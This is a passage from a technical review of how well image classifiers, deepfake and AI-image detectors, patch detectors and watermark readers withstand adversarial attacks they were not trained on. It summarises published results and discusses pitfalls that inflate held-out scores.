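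| L-infinity PGD only | 16.9 | 16.9 | 28.9 | 12.1 |
| Average of three attacks | 14.2 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 4.0 |
| Average of three attacks, with REx | 23.5 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 31.8 |

On the attacks missing from its own training, the REx model reached 27.9% accuracy, compared with 16.9% for the PGD model. But the PGD model's unseen attacks included Carlini-Wagner, which the REx model had trained on. On the attacks that neither model had trained on, the PGD model was slightly ahead. For ordinary pixel changes, then, REx mainly recovered the robustness that averaging over three attacks had lost. The evidence that robustness carries over is stronger for attacks that use new mechanisms. REx raised accuracy on StAdv to 31.8%, and on recolouring it reached 63.5%, compared with 50.5% for the PGD model.

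### Training on changes that people hardly notice

Another approach is to train on one broad attack that covers many narrower ones. An L-infinity limit would have to be very large to allow the pixel changes that a slight warp produces, and training at such a size ruins accuracy. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced it with a limit on how different two images look. Their distance measure, LPIPS, passes both images through a neural network, normalises the activity in each layer and measures how far apart the results are:

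$$d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Here φ(x) is the normalised activity for image x. Perceptual adversarial training solves the same problem as ordinary adversarial training, but the attacker may use any image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The researchers checked the measure against human judgement. Participants saw an original photograph and an attacked version for one second each, and said whether the two were the same. For each of seven attacks at three strengths, the researchers collected about 1,000 answers. The share of "different" answers correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with the distance calculated from the layer activity of AlexNet, an older image classifier.

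The following accuracies are for ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet-100. In the last column, the attacker may choose L-infinity, L2, JPEG, StAdv or recolouring for each image.

| Training | Untouched | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 12.3 |
| One of the five, chosen at random each step | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
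| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 32.5 |

The perceptual model was not trained on any of the five attacks, yet it was by far the most robust when the attacker could choose among them. It was still less robust to L-infinity and L2 attacks than the models trained on them.

These attacks were only partly unfamiliar to the model. Dai and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the perceptual attack already includes a large part of what the others can do. The test therefore measures how well a broad attack covers narrower ones, more than how well robustness extends beyond the training attacks. The strongest perceptual attack also reduced the same model to 2.4% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, variation regularisation raised accuracy against that attack from 9.8% to 30.8%, but accuracy against four other attacks together rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

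### Rejecting uncertain images

All the methods so far try to label attacked images correctly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this is the wrong behaviour to extend to unfamiliar attacks. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a classifier to be confident about everything near a training image. Extending that confidence indefinitely makes no sense, because an image that keeps changing will eventually show something else. Uncertainty is easier to extend, because "don't know" is a reasonable answer far from any familiar image.

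In their method, the target for an attacked training image mixes the correct label with equal probabilities for all K classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\tfrac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\varrho}$$

Here onehot(y) gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, and ϱ sets how quickly the target probability for the correct class falls as distortion increases. With ten classes and ϱ = 10, that target is 100% for an untouched image, about 41% at a tenth of the allowed distortion, and 10.1% at half of it, which is close to the 10% chance of a random guess. The training attack also changes to search for the image that makes the classifier most confident in any wrong class, since a low-confidence mistake would be rejected.

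In use, the classifier rejects any image for which its confidence is below a threshold, set to keep 99% of the untouched images it labels correctly. Stutz and colleagues trained only on L-infinity attacks but report better robustness than ordinary adversarial training against larger L-infinity attacks, L2 and L1 attacks, attacks that change only a few pixels, and attacks that alter a frame around the picture. Their test attacks also maximised confidence, directly targeting the rejection rule.

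This method makes the classifier's output drop quickly from confident to undecided under attack, whereas variation regularisation keeps it steady. It suits a service that can ask for another photograph or pass the case to a person. Its scores are not comparable with plain robust accuracy, because a refusal to classify an image doesn't count as a mistake.

### Fine-tuning on new attacks as they appear

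A developer may be able to make a robust classifier resist more attacks without retraining it from scratch. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned classifiers that were already robust under one distance limit. Three passes through the training data on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet, made them robust under L1, L2 and L-infinity limits together, even if the original classifier had no resistance to one of the three.

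The method trains on L1 and L-infinity attacks, the two extremes, and leaves out L2, which lies between them. Each batch uses one attack, and the method picks the one with the higher recent loss more often. If the losses are 0.6 and 0.3, for instance, it picks the first attack with probability two-thirds.

Dai and colleagues (2025) extend this to attacks that become known one after another. They require a defence to cope moderately well with each new attack as soon as it appears, and well with all known attacks after a set period for fine-tuning. The first requirement amounts to a held-out test with each new attack.

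They also replace the earlier bound with one that does not require either attack to contain the other. In simplified form,

$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; M\,\big(D_1 + D_2\big) + \text{sampling term}$$

where D₁ and D₂ are the largest distances that each attack can move an image's logits from their untouched values, averaged over images, and M limits how fast the loss changes with the logits. Their penalty therefore reduces the distance between attacked and untouched logits. They use it both in the initial training and in later fine-tuning.

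In this experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained a classifier on L2 attacks and then fine-tuned it on StAdv alone:

| | L2 (first attack) | StAdv (second attack) | L-infinity (unseen) | Recolouring (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, after L2 training | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| No penalty, after fine-tuning | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| With penalty, after L2 training | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 |
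| With penalty, after fine-tuning | 62.2 | 61.5 | 21.4 | 70.9 |

The classifier lost 24 points on the old attack when it was fine-tuned without the penalty, and less than eight with it. The penalty also made the classifier start out much better against StAdv, but the initial training took about twice as long.

The researchers next added L-infinity attacks, then recolouring. With Croce and Hein's sampling rule, which keeps sampling the earlier attacks, the final classifier had 34.9% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the four. Without the penalty, it had 29.4%. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 27. Training from scratch also did better than fine-tuning on two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class part of ImageNet. Fine-tuning is faster, but may therefore produce a somewhat less robust classifier.

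### More attacks, or different ones?

Adding attacks that resemble the existing ones seems to do little for robustness to unfamiliar attacks. In the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, training on L2 and L-infinity attacks together was hardly better than training on L2 alone. Adding attacks can even reduce robustness. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, plain averaging over three attacks gave 16.9% accuracy on the attacks no model saw, compared with 28.9% for training on PGD alone.

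Adding an attack from a new family to the training can help against one unseen attack and hurt against another. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the L2 classifier on StAdv alone, its accuracy on unseen L-infinity attacks fell from 28.4% to 6.1%. When they kept training on L2 as well and used the more damaging attack for each image, it still fell to 12.5%. But when they then added L-infinity attacks to that classifier's training, its accuracy on unseen recolouring rose from 49.0% to 65.7%.

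How training combines the attacks also matters. The ImageNet-100 model trained on one of five attacks, drawn at random at each step, had only 0.9% accuracy when the attacker could choose the attack, compared with 12.3% for the model trained on L2 alone. Part of the reason may be that each attack appeared in only a fifth of the training steps. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues compared drawing one of four attacks at random with training on the most damaging of the four for each image. Random choice gave 0.7% accuracy and the second method gave 21.4%, but the second method took far more computation.

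A classifier trained on every individual attack can still be vulnerable to combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier on both L-infinity noise and rotations, then attacked it with a mixture of the two, each at reduced strength. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

None of these experiments separates the effect of the number of attacks from the effect of their variety. A direct test would compare a classifier trained on four variants of PGD with one trained on four attacks from different families, training both on the same number of attack images and testing both on the same held-out attacks. Until someone runs this test, it is safer for a developer to add one attack at a time and keep it only if accuracy doesn't fall on a validation family that differs from both the old attacks and the new one.

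## Do detectors and watermark readers cope with an attack they were not trained on?

A detector has an easier task than a classifier because it doesn't have to recover the right label. It may detect a new attack almost as well as the one it was trained on if the two are similar. On other attacks it can perform close to chance, and its score on seen attacks does little to predict this.

### Eight gradient attacks on photographs of faces

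Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained a detector on one attack at a time and tested it on eight. They started from CLIP, kept its parameters fixed and trained only two small additions, one that adjusts the image features and one that adjusts the text describing the classes "clean" and "adversarial". The additions have 0.59 million parameters, compared with 11.18 million for a ResNet-18 detector.

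After training on FGSM alone, the detector averaged about 99.8% accuracy on five other attacks: BIM, PGD, and versions of FGSM with a random first step, momentum or randomly resized inputs. Its accuracy was 98.4% on TI-FGSM, which is designed to keep working when the image shifts slightly, and 94.5% on TIPIM, a method for hiding a person's identity from face recognition.

On TIPIM, the researchers also report a macro-F1 of 84.39%, which looks much worse than 94.5% accuracy. The F1 score of a class is

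$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of images correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it and FN the number wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the average over the two classes, so a class with few images counts as much as a class with many.

The published pairs of accuracy and macro-F1 scores fit a test set in which only about 7% of the images were clean. Flagging every image in such a set would give 93% accuracy, only 1.5 points below the detector's 94.5%, but a macro-F1 of 48%, far below the detector's. The detector's extra errors on TIPIM must be missed attacks, since the attack has no effect on the clean images. By this calculation, it missed about 6% of TIPIM images and under 1% of images from the five closest relatives of FGSM.

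TIPIM was not consistently the hardest attack. The researchers ran the experiment at two distortion sizes, 5/255 and 10/255. In the second set of results, macro-F1 after FGSM training was 98.76% on TIPIM and about 94% on TI-FGSM. They attribute the low TIPIM score in the first set to a difference between physical and digital attacks. This is unconvincing, because they made the TIPIM images digitally, like the other seven kinds, and the difference doesn't explain why the TIPIM score was high in the second set.

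Transfer between two attacks also depended on which one the detector was trained on. In the first set of results, a detector trained on TIPIM had a macro-F1 of 95.80% on FGSM images, about 11 points higher than one trained on FGSM and tested on TIPIM. The best single attack to train on was the version of FGSM with randomly resized inputs, which gave an average macro-F1 of 98.4% on the seven attacks left out, with a lowest score of 94.1%.

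These are good results, but all eight attacks spread faint noise over the whole picture. No control was trained on random noise, so the detector may have learned to notice any such disturbance. The clean and attacked faces also came from two versions of the same photo collection, which may have given the detector a shortcut of the kind the next section covers.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small, visible pattern that an attacker can print and stick on an object. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted each of ten patches from a published set onto 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO, another standard collection. They trained each detector on clean photographs and photographs with one patch, then tested it on new photographs with the other nine.

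Each detector had two parts. A pretrained network, either VGG16 or a vision transformer (ViT), turned the photograph into features, and a simple classifier sorted the features into "clean" and "patched". This table gives average accuracies in per cent for a linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent:

| Features | Seen patch, COCO | Unseen patches, COCO | Seen patch, ImageNet | Unseen patches, ImageNet |
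|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97.8 | 71.2 | 97.9 | 69.3 |
| ViT | 96.8 | 79.9 | 96.5 | 76.9 |

VGG16 was slightly better on the seen patch and much worse on the others. The best combination on seen patches was VGG16 with AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple rules, at 99.3% on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. AdaBoost was also one of the two classifiers whose scores fell most on unseen patches, so a developer who chose the combination with the best score on seen patches would have picked one of the worst options for new patches.

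Accuracy also depended on which patch was used for training. With ViT features on COCO, average accuracy on the other nine patches ranged from 73% to 86%. Adding ordinary image noise to the test photographs lowered accuracy by about another five or six points.

Kumar and Agarwal recommend the ViT combination because it did best on the unseen patches. The patches therefore served as a validation set, so 79.9% and 76.9% are probably a little optimistic. An older approach, fine-tuning the small network MobileNet-V2, did better on ImageNet, though its results varied more.

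Detection transferred much less well between the ten patches than between FGSM and PGD, even though the patches belong to one family. This is probably because a detector trained on a single patch can learn colours and shapes that other patches don't share, whereas many gradient attacks leave similar fine noise. The experiment did not include printing and photographing the patches, which would change how they look.

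### Hard to detect or hard to transfer to

A low score on a held-out attack can have two causes. The attack may leave few traces, so that detectors struggle with it even after training on it, or it may leave plenty of traces that differ from those of the other attacks. *PulseGuard* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) provides the comparison needed to tell these causes apart.

Harraq and Aldwairi studied talking-face generators, which animate a single photograph to match a sound recording. In a real video, blood flow causes faint, regular colour changes in the skin. Their detector uses a program called RhythmFormer to turn 160 frames of video into a curve of these changes, and a small network then predicts whether the curve comes from a real person. Other ways of extracting a curve worked about as well, so the useful signal may be a more general pattern in how colours change over time, and Harraq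 and Aldwairi do not claim that the detector recognises a heartbeat.

The collection contains 590 real videos of 59 celebrities and 20,279 fakes from seven generators. No celebrity appears in both the training and evaluation videos. The researchers trained one detector on all seven generators, the equivalent of the all-attacks model described earlier, and seven more that each left out one generator. The last column below shows the share of the detector's AUC above 0.5, the score for guessing, that remained when the generator was left out of training.

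| Generator | AUC, in training | AUC, withheld | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real3DPortrait | 0.937 | 0.730 | 53% |
| EDTalk | 0.903 | 0.852 | 87% |
| SadTalker | 0.890 | 0.863 | 93% |
| AniTalker | 0.866 | 0.843 | 94% |
| FLOAT | 0.787 | 0.768 | 93% |
| EchoMimic | 0.758 | 0.656 | 60% |
| IP-LAP | 0.617 | 0.567 | 57% |
| Mean | 0.823 | 0.754 | 79% |

Real3DPortrait and FLOAT had similar AUCs when withheld from training, 0.730 and 0.768, but for different reasons. Real3DPortrait was the easiest of the seven to detect once its videos were in the training set, so its traces are strong but unlike those of the others. Collecting examples and retraining should therefore help a developer who encounters it. Retraining on FLOAT would raise its AUC only to 0.787, so detectors need a better signal for it.

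IP-LAP was hard to detect even when the detector had trained on it, with an AUC only 0.117 better than guessing. Withholding it from training lowered that AUC by only 0.05, about as much as for EDTalk, but the detector lost more than 40% of its advantage over guessing.

The joint detector also performed worse than separate detectors, each trained and tested on one generator, with a mean AUC of 0.823 compared with 0.890. Using a separate detector improved detection of EchoMimic most, raising the AUC from 0.758 to 0.880.

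How hard a generator's fakes are to detect also depends on the detector. Harraq and Aldwairi ran DeepFakesON-Phys, an older detector based on the same idea, on the talking-face videos. Its developers had reported an AUC of 0.999 on face swaps, which put a fake face on a real video, but its AUC on talking faces was 0.576. It did best on FLOAT, at 0.716, and worst on SadTalker, at 0.384, so it usually rated SadTalker's fakes as more genuine than real videos. For PulseGuard, SadTalker was among the easier generators and FLOAT among the harder ones. The older detector's face finder works poorly on turned heads, which probably explains part of its drop in AUC.

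Small differences between generators in the table mean little, because the sample has only 59 people and the real and fake videos also differ in frame rate.

### Withholding up to 13 of 16 image generators

Leaving out one generator at a time is a mild test if the remaining ones are varied. *UniGADD* (Tomczyk, Aghasanli and Angelov, 2026) made the test harder by withholding up to 13 of 16 image generators. Eight of the 16 were diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The other eight were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type trained against a network that classifies images as real or fake.

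Their detector takes image features from a frozen DINOv2 model and learns a projection in which real pictures form compact clusters and each known generator's fakes form a cluster of their own. A new picture counts as real if the nearest cluster centre belongs to real pictures. Fakes from an unknown generator are meant to fall outside the real clusters, but a fake that does so still counts as real if every fake cluster's centre is further away.

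When one generator at a time was withheld from training, the detector averaged 94.3% accuracy on the seen generators and 85.5% on the withheld one, where guessing gives 50%. A plain linear classifier on DINOv2 features scored 90.3% on the seen generators but only 53.8% on the withheld one, so good pretrained features alone were not enough to generalise to an unseen generator.

When larger numbers were withheld, the researchers averaged over ten random selections. The table also includes UnivFD, an earlier detector built on CLIP. All figures are percentage accuracies.

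| Generators withheld | UniGADD, seen | UniGADD, unseen | UnivFD, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 85.5 | 73.6 |
| 3 | 94.2 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| 5 | 93.8 | 87.4 | 86.9 |
| 7 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 83.7 |
| 9 | 91.9 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 11 | 90.9 | 84.6 | 72.3 |
| 13 | 91.0 | 71.0 | 55.9 |

UniGADD's accuracy on unseen generators rose until seven were withheld, and UnivFD's was 13 points higher with three withheld than with one, even though fewer generators remained for training. Much of this probably depends on which generators were in each selection, so differences of a few points between rows are not a trend. The fall with 13 withheld is clearer, because both detectors' accuracy dropped sharply when only three generators remained for training. Accuracy on the seen generators barely changed, so a developer tracking only that figure would have missed the drop.

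Additional tests by Tomczyk and colleagues are another reason for caution about the 85.5%. When they varied the number of clusters and the threshold that separates a cluster's core from its edge, unseen accuracy was only 46% to 57%. In another test, the full refinement step reached 61.2%, while versions that used only one of its two parts reached 71.4% and 73.0%. The researchers do not explain why these figures are so much lower than the main result.

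### Fine-tuning on one generator's hardest fakes

A developer with only one image generator can still vary the fakes it produces. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) started with detectors trained on real photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They suspected that these detectors relied on patterns tied to the random noise from which the model generates each image.

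One study kept the text prompt and the generator fixed and adjusted only the starting noise until the detector classified the finished picture as real. This attack succeeded for all 1,000 prompts, often within about ten adjustments. The generator could have produced these pictures by chance, and no noise was added to their pixels. The study then fine-tuned the detectors on 6,000 of them together with the original training set.

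The effect depended on the detector and on how much of it was fine-tuned. The table shows the detectors' average accuracies on two groups of test sets. The similar group contains Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself, its successor 1.5 and Wukong, and the original detectors already did well on all three. The dissimilar group contains Midjourney, ADM, GLIDE, VQDM and BigGAN.

| Detector and fine-tuning | Similar, before | Similar, after | Dissimilar, before | Dissimilar, after |
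|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, all parameters | 98.6 | 83.6 | 53.1 | 68.5 |
| CLIP, all parameters | 94.9 | 87.1 | 69.8 | 83.7 |
| CLIP, small added matrices (LoRA, rank 4) | 94.9 | 97.5 | 69.8 | 92.9 |

ResNet-50 gained about 15 points on dissimilar generators and lost 15 on similar ones, including the one it had trained on. That makes it worse for a service that mostly receives Stable Diffusion pictures. Fine-tuning all of CLIP produced a similar but smaller gain and loss.

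LoRA avoided the loss. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, whose size is set by the rank. The rank-4 version improved on every test set. A plausible reason is that it keeps more of what CLIP learned from its much larger training collection. Rank 4 averaged 94.6% across all eight sets. Ranks 8 and 16 averaged over 91%, but did slightly worse than before on Stable Diffusion pictures.

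LoRA or extra training alone is unlikely to have produced the gain. When Zhou and colleagues used the same LoRA set-up with pictures altered by FGSM, PGD or momentum FGSM, average accuracy rose from 79.2% to between 81.8% and 83.5%, far short of the 94.6% reached with noise-optimised pictures. The kind of attack image therefore accounted for most of the gain. This comparison is not quite a clean-trained control, which would have added 6,000 ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures.

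The best detector also did well on newer generators. It averaged 96.8% on pictures made by Flux, Stable Diffusion 3 and other models with long prompts and many styles, compared with 73.5% for the best competitor. Some detectors scored below 1%, which suggests that these test sets contain only fakes, so the scores are detection rates and don't account for false alarms.

The same detector did much worse on Chameleon, a set of varied AI-generated pictures gathered "in the wild". It recognised 90.2% of the real photographs but only 33.9% of the fakes. This result is probably more relevant to someone checking pictures found online than the detector's success on test pictures that researchers made with the newest generators.

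### Adversarially trained deepfake detectors

An attacker can also alter an existing fake until a detector classifies it as real, or adjust the generator so that its fakes evade detection. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent detectors, without further training, on fakes from a generator adjusted in this way. Their accuracies ranged from 48.7% to 81.9%.

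The usual remedy is to train on attacked images. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested how well this protects against an attack left out of training. They used five face-forgery detectors and three attacks (FGSM, PGD and FPBA), all at a distortion size of 9/255. FPBA disturbs both the pixels and the frequency patterns that some detectors rely on. They trained every version from scratch, and attacked images always made up 20% of the training set, split equally between the attacks when there were several.

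The table gives the attack success rate over all attacked images, averaged over the five detectors. Lower is better.

| Test attack | Undefended | Trained on this attack | Trained on one other attack | Trained on both other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 0.1 | 50.6 (FGSM), 52.3 (FPBA) | 29.7 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 0.4 | 31.1 (PGD), 32.1 (FPBA) | 29.7 |
| FPBA | 85.8 | 1.4 | 29.5 (PGD), 43.4 (FGSM) | 35.7 |

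After training on an attack, the detector almost always resisted it. After training only on other attacks, it was fooled roughly 30% to 50% of the time. Every trained version was still much harder to fool than the undefended detector.

The experiment kept the number of attacked images the same, so it gives some evidence on whether training on more kinds of attack helps. Against PGD, training on two other attacks was about 21 points better than training on either alone. Against FGSM, training on two attacks made little difference. Against FPBA, training on PGD alone was better than training on PGD and FGSM together. Serrano and colleagues conclude that diversity improves robustness, but it clearly did so in only one of these three comparisons.

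The researchers computed the attacks on the undefended version of each detector, so the test images are transfer attacks against the retrained versions, although the researchers call the setting white-box. An attacker with access to the retrained detector might do considerably more damage.

All of these figures come from FaceForensics++, the collection that the detectors trained on. The researchers repeated the tests on Celeb-DF-v2, which has different faces and a different face-swapping method. On that collection, the defence trained on two attacks and tested on the third did worse than no defence. The attack success rate rose from 65.1% to 68.1% for PGD, from 48.4% to 55.5% for FGSM and from 45.5% to 64.1% for FPBA. Attacks computed on a different detector gave the same pattern.

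The detectors recognised unattacked fakes at least as well after adversarial training, with an average AUC on Celeb-DF-v2 of about 82%, compared with 79.8% without it. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had fitted the traces of particular attacks too closely. Part of the rise in the attack's success rate may also come from the decision threshold, which affects that rate but not AUC. In either case, a developer who tested the held-out attack only on familiar data would have approved a defence that raised the attack's success rate on unfamiliar data. Developers should therefore also run the held-out attack on a second collection of images.

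### Physical fakes and watermarks

Researchers also test face and fingerprint checks on held-out types of physical fake. The protocol for SiW-M, a collection of face videos, withholds one type of fake from training at a time. The LivDet fingerprint competitions test entries on fakes made from materials that the organisers have not disclosed.

With a public collection, every developer has the withheld fakes and can adjust a method until it does well on them. Keeping the test materials undisclosed prevents this, but a team may already have made its own fakes from the same material. Entrants would have to list the materials they trained on to show whether the test material was new to their detectors.

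As with PulseGuard, the reason a check misses an attack matters because the remedies differ in cost. If it misses silicone masks only because it has never trained on any, adding a few to the training data may solve the problem. If it misses them even after training, the device may need another sensor, such as one for depth or heat.

A watermark reader has an advantage over any of these detectors because its developer designed the mark it looks for and doesn't have to guess what traces an attack will leave. In a held-out test, the developer fine-tunes the encoder and decoder on some ways of damaging the mark, then measures how often the decoder still finds the mark after it is damaged in a different way.

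The false-positive rate can even follow from a calculation. Suppose the mark consists of n bits, and the bits read from an unmarked picture behave like independent coin tosses. The chance that at least k of them match by accident is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 2^{-n}$$

If each decoded bit is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, an unmarked picture has about a 0.1% chance of matching at least 25 of the watermark's 32 bits. Real decoders may not meet these assumptions, so the developer should measure the rate on unmarked pictures.

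The threshold makes the detection rate very sensitive to the strength of the attack. If a seen attack flips each bit with a probability of 10%, the reader finds the mark in about 99% of pictures. If the held-out attack flips each bit with a probability of 30%, the reader still gets 70% of the bits right, but it finds the mark in only 21% of pictures. The share of correct bits is therefore worth reporting next to the detection rate, since it shows how close a reader is to a sharp drop in detection.

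The choice of held-out attack can matter just as much. Of the two regeneration attacks mentioned in the first section, one almost never removed the watermark and the other usually did.

### Where the uses differ

Because the detectors are scored on different scales, the share of its margin over guessing that each one kept on an unseen attack gives only a rough comparison. PulseGuard kept 79% on average when a generator was withheld, and UniGADD about 80%. The patch detector with ViT features kept 64% on COCO and 58% on ImageNet. Results for the two fake detectors varied widely between generators. The patch detector was trained on a single patch, whereas the other two were trained on at least six generators.

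Scores on attacks seen in training were a poor guide to performance on unseen attacks in every use with published comparisons. For patches, VGG16 had a higher seen score than ViT. UniGADD and a linear classifier had nearly the same seen score. The adversarially trained deepfake detectors had almost perfect seen scores whichever attack they had trained on.

The uses differ more in what a developer can do about a bad result. The developer of a watermark can make the mark stronger, though this degrades the picture somewhat, and the developer of a face check can require a second attempt or use another sensor. A detector of fake pictures has only the picture to work with, and the makers of the next generator may remove the traces it depends on without knowing that the detector exists.

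## Which mistakes make a held-out score too high?

Most mistakes in a held-out test raise the score, either because the defence gets information about the withheld attack or because that attack is easier to defend against than it looks. Developers can't detect these mistakes from the score alone, so they have to check for each one.

### Near copies of a training attack

A held-out score can be too high when the held-out attack works in much the same way as one used in fine-tuning. PGD, BIM and MI-FGSM all follow the gradient in small steps under the same distance limit, so fine-tuning a defence on PGD already trains it against most of what the other two do. This is probably why the face detector in the last section, trained only on FGSM, did so well on closely related attacks.

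Computing the attack on a different network makes it look new but may change little. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, studied seven detectors of AI-generated pictures. They computed PGD images on each detector in turn, at a distortion size of 16/255, and tried them on the other six. For four of the seven, this table shows by how many per cent the attack lowered each detector's AUC:

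| Attack computed on | CLIP-based A | CLIP-based B | ResNet-based A | ResNet-based B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based A | 100.0 | 92.4 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| CLIP-based B | 77.6 | 93.7 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-based A | 7.3 | 35.2 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-based B | 9.9 | 41.4 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

The four detectors come from four papers, but the first two use CLIP features and the last two are versions of a ResNet-50. Attacks transferred well within each pair and mostly badly between the pairs.

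This experiment does not measure a held-out score, because nobody fine-tuned the detectors on attack images. But if images computed on one CLIP-based detector fool another almost as well as the second detector's own attack images do, the two sets probably have a lot in common. A defence fine-tuned on one set would then already be partly trained against the other. Attack images can also transfer in only one direction. Images computed on the two ResNet-based detectors cut the AUC of a ConvNeXt-based detector by 66% and 91%, while images computed on the ConvNeXt detector cut the ResNet detectors' AUC by less than 8%.

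Similarities between detectors also affect one of RAID's own results. Eddoubi and colleagues computed attack images on six detectors together and tested them on a seventh, using each of the seven as the target in turn. The targets lost between 55% and 98% of their AUC. For five of them, the other six included at least one detector with the same kind of network. Those five lost 88% on average, and the other two lost 66%. Among detectors outside the seven, one group of four lost only 13% to 28%, but two in another group of five lost more than 60%. Here the similarities make an attack look stronger than it is, and they could do the same for a defence.

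To check whether a held-out attack is nearly a copy of a training attack, a developer can run it and the training attacks on several undefended models and compare the results model by model. RAID's figures include PGD, APGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and CWA, an attack designed to transfer between models. At 16/255, APGD's effect was within about four percentage points of PGD's on all seven detectors, while CWA's was up to 21 points larger. A developer who had trained on PGD would therefore learn little from holding out APGD and probably somewhat more from holding out CWA, though all three belong to the L-infinity family. Attacks with matching success rates may still leave different traces, but a match is a good reason to look for a different attack to hold out.

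The remedy is to hold out the whole family of attacks, including those computed on networks of the same type, and to state which training attack is most similar to the held-out one.

It also helps to name each test precisely. *NeuroTrace* uses "multi-attack robustness" for a detector trained on all six of its test attacks, which scored 99.75% or 100%. It reserves "cross-threat transfer" for training on white-box attacks and testing on black-box ones, or the reverse, where the detector scored 96.7% to 100%. Even the second result needs some caution, because white-box and black-box attacks may change the picture in much the same way. The black-box attack SPSA, for example, estimates the gradient by trial and error and then follows it under the same distance limit as PGD. The published percentages also fit a test with only 30 attacked and 30 clean images per attack, and catching all 30 attacked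 images is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 88%.

### File formats, image sizes and frame rates

A held-out score can be too high if the real and fake images were prepared differently. Suppose all the real photographs are JPEG files and all the fakes are in a lossless format. JPEG compression leaves faint traces in the pixels, so a detector can learn that pictures with those traces are real. If the held-out generator's pictures are also lossless, the same rule works on them, and the detector gets a high score without having learned anything about generated pictures.

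*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports that some collections have this fault. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that detectors trained on GenImage, a widely used collection of real and generated pictures, learn from differences in compression and image size between the two. Removing those differences made the detectors substantially more robust to JPEG compression. It also significantly changed their results on generators they had not trained on, so cross-generator scores from the original collection are not a reliable way to compare detectors.

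The effect can be large, but it is hard to isolate. RAID uses a collection in which each fake has the same file format and compression strength as the matching real photograph. On these pictures, a detector from 2020 had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. After Eddoubi and colleagues retrained it on the same collection, it reached 0.99. They suspect that the matched compression and the different choice of pictures caused the low first score. But the detector was first trained on fakes made by a GAN, and all the fakes in this collection came from diffusion models, so the change of generator may explain much of the low score.

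In video, a detector can use the frame rate as a similar shortcut. In the talking-face collection that Harraq and Aldwairi used, real videos run at 30 frames per second and fakes at 24 or 25. Their detector reads 160 frames at a time, which cover 5.3 seconds of a real video but at least 6.4 seconds of a fake. Any regular colour change therefore appears at a different speed in the two classes, however good the fake is.

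Two experiments tested whether differences in frame rate inflated the score. The first used only real videos, with a second copy of each made at 25 frames per second. A classifier trained to tell the copies apart reached an AUC of 0.631, so frame rate alone leaves a trace that a detector could use. The second experiment repeated the main one with all videos, real and fake, converted to 30 frames per second. The detector's AUC would have fallen if it had depended on frame rate, but it rose from 0.822 to 0.846, and the score on the hardest generator, IP-LAP, rose from 0.617 to 0.704. Frame rate therefore did not inflate the original score. About 0.006 of the rise came from leaving out some short clips that were slightly harder than average.

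Tests on adversarial images can have the same fault. The clean photographs may be the original JPEG files, while the attack program shrinks its copies, alters them and saves them in a lossless format. This may have affected the face experiment in the last section, which used two versions of one photo collection. A simple check is to run clean photographs through the complete attack program with the distortion size set to zero. The detector should flag no more of these than of the untouched originals.

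*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* averages scores separately over sets of real and generated pictures where the real photographs are compressed and sets where they are uncompressed. In the second group, the generated pictures are uncompressed too, so a detector can't raise its score by relying on JPEG traces.

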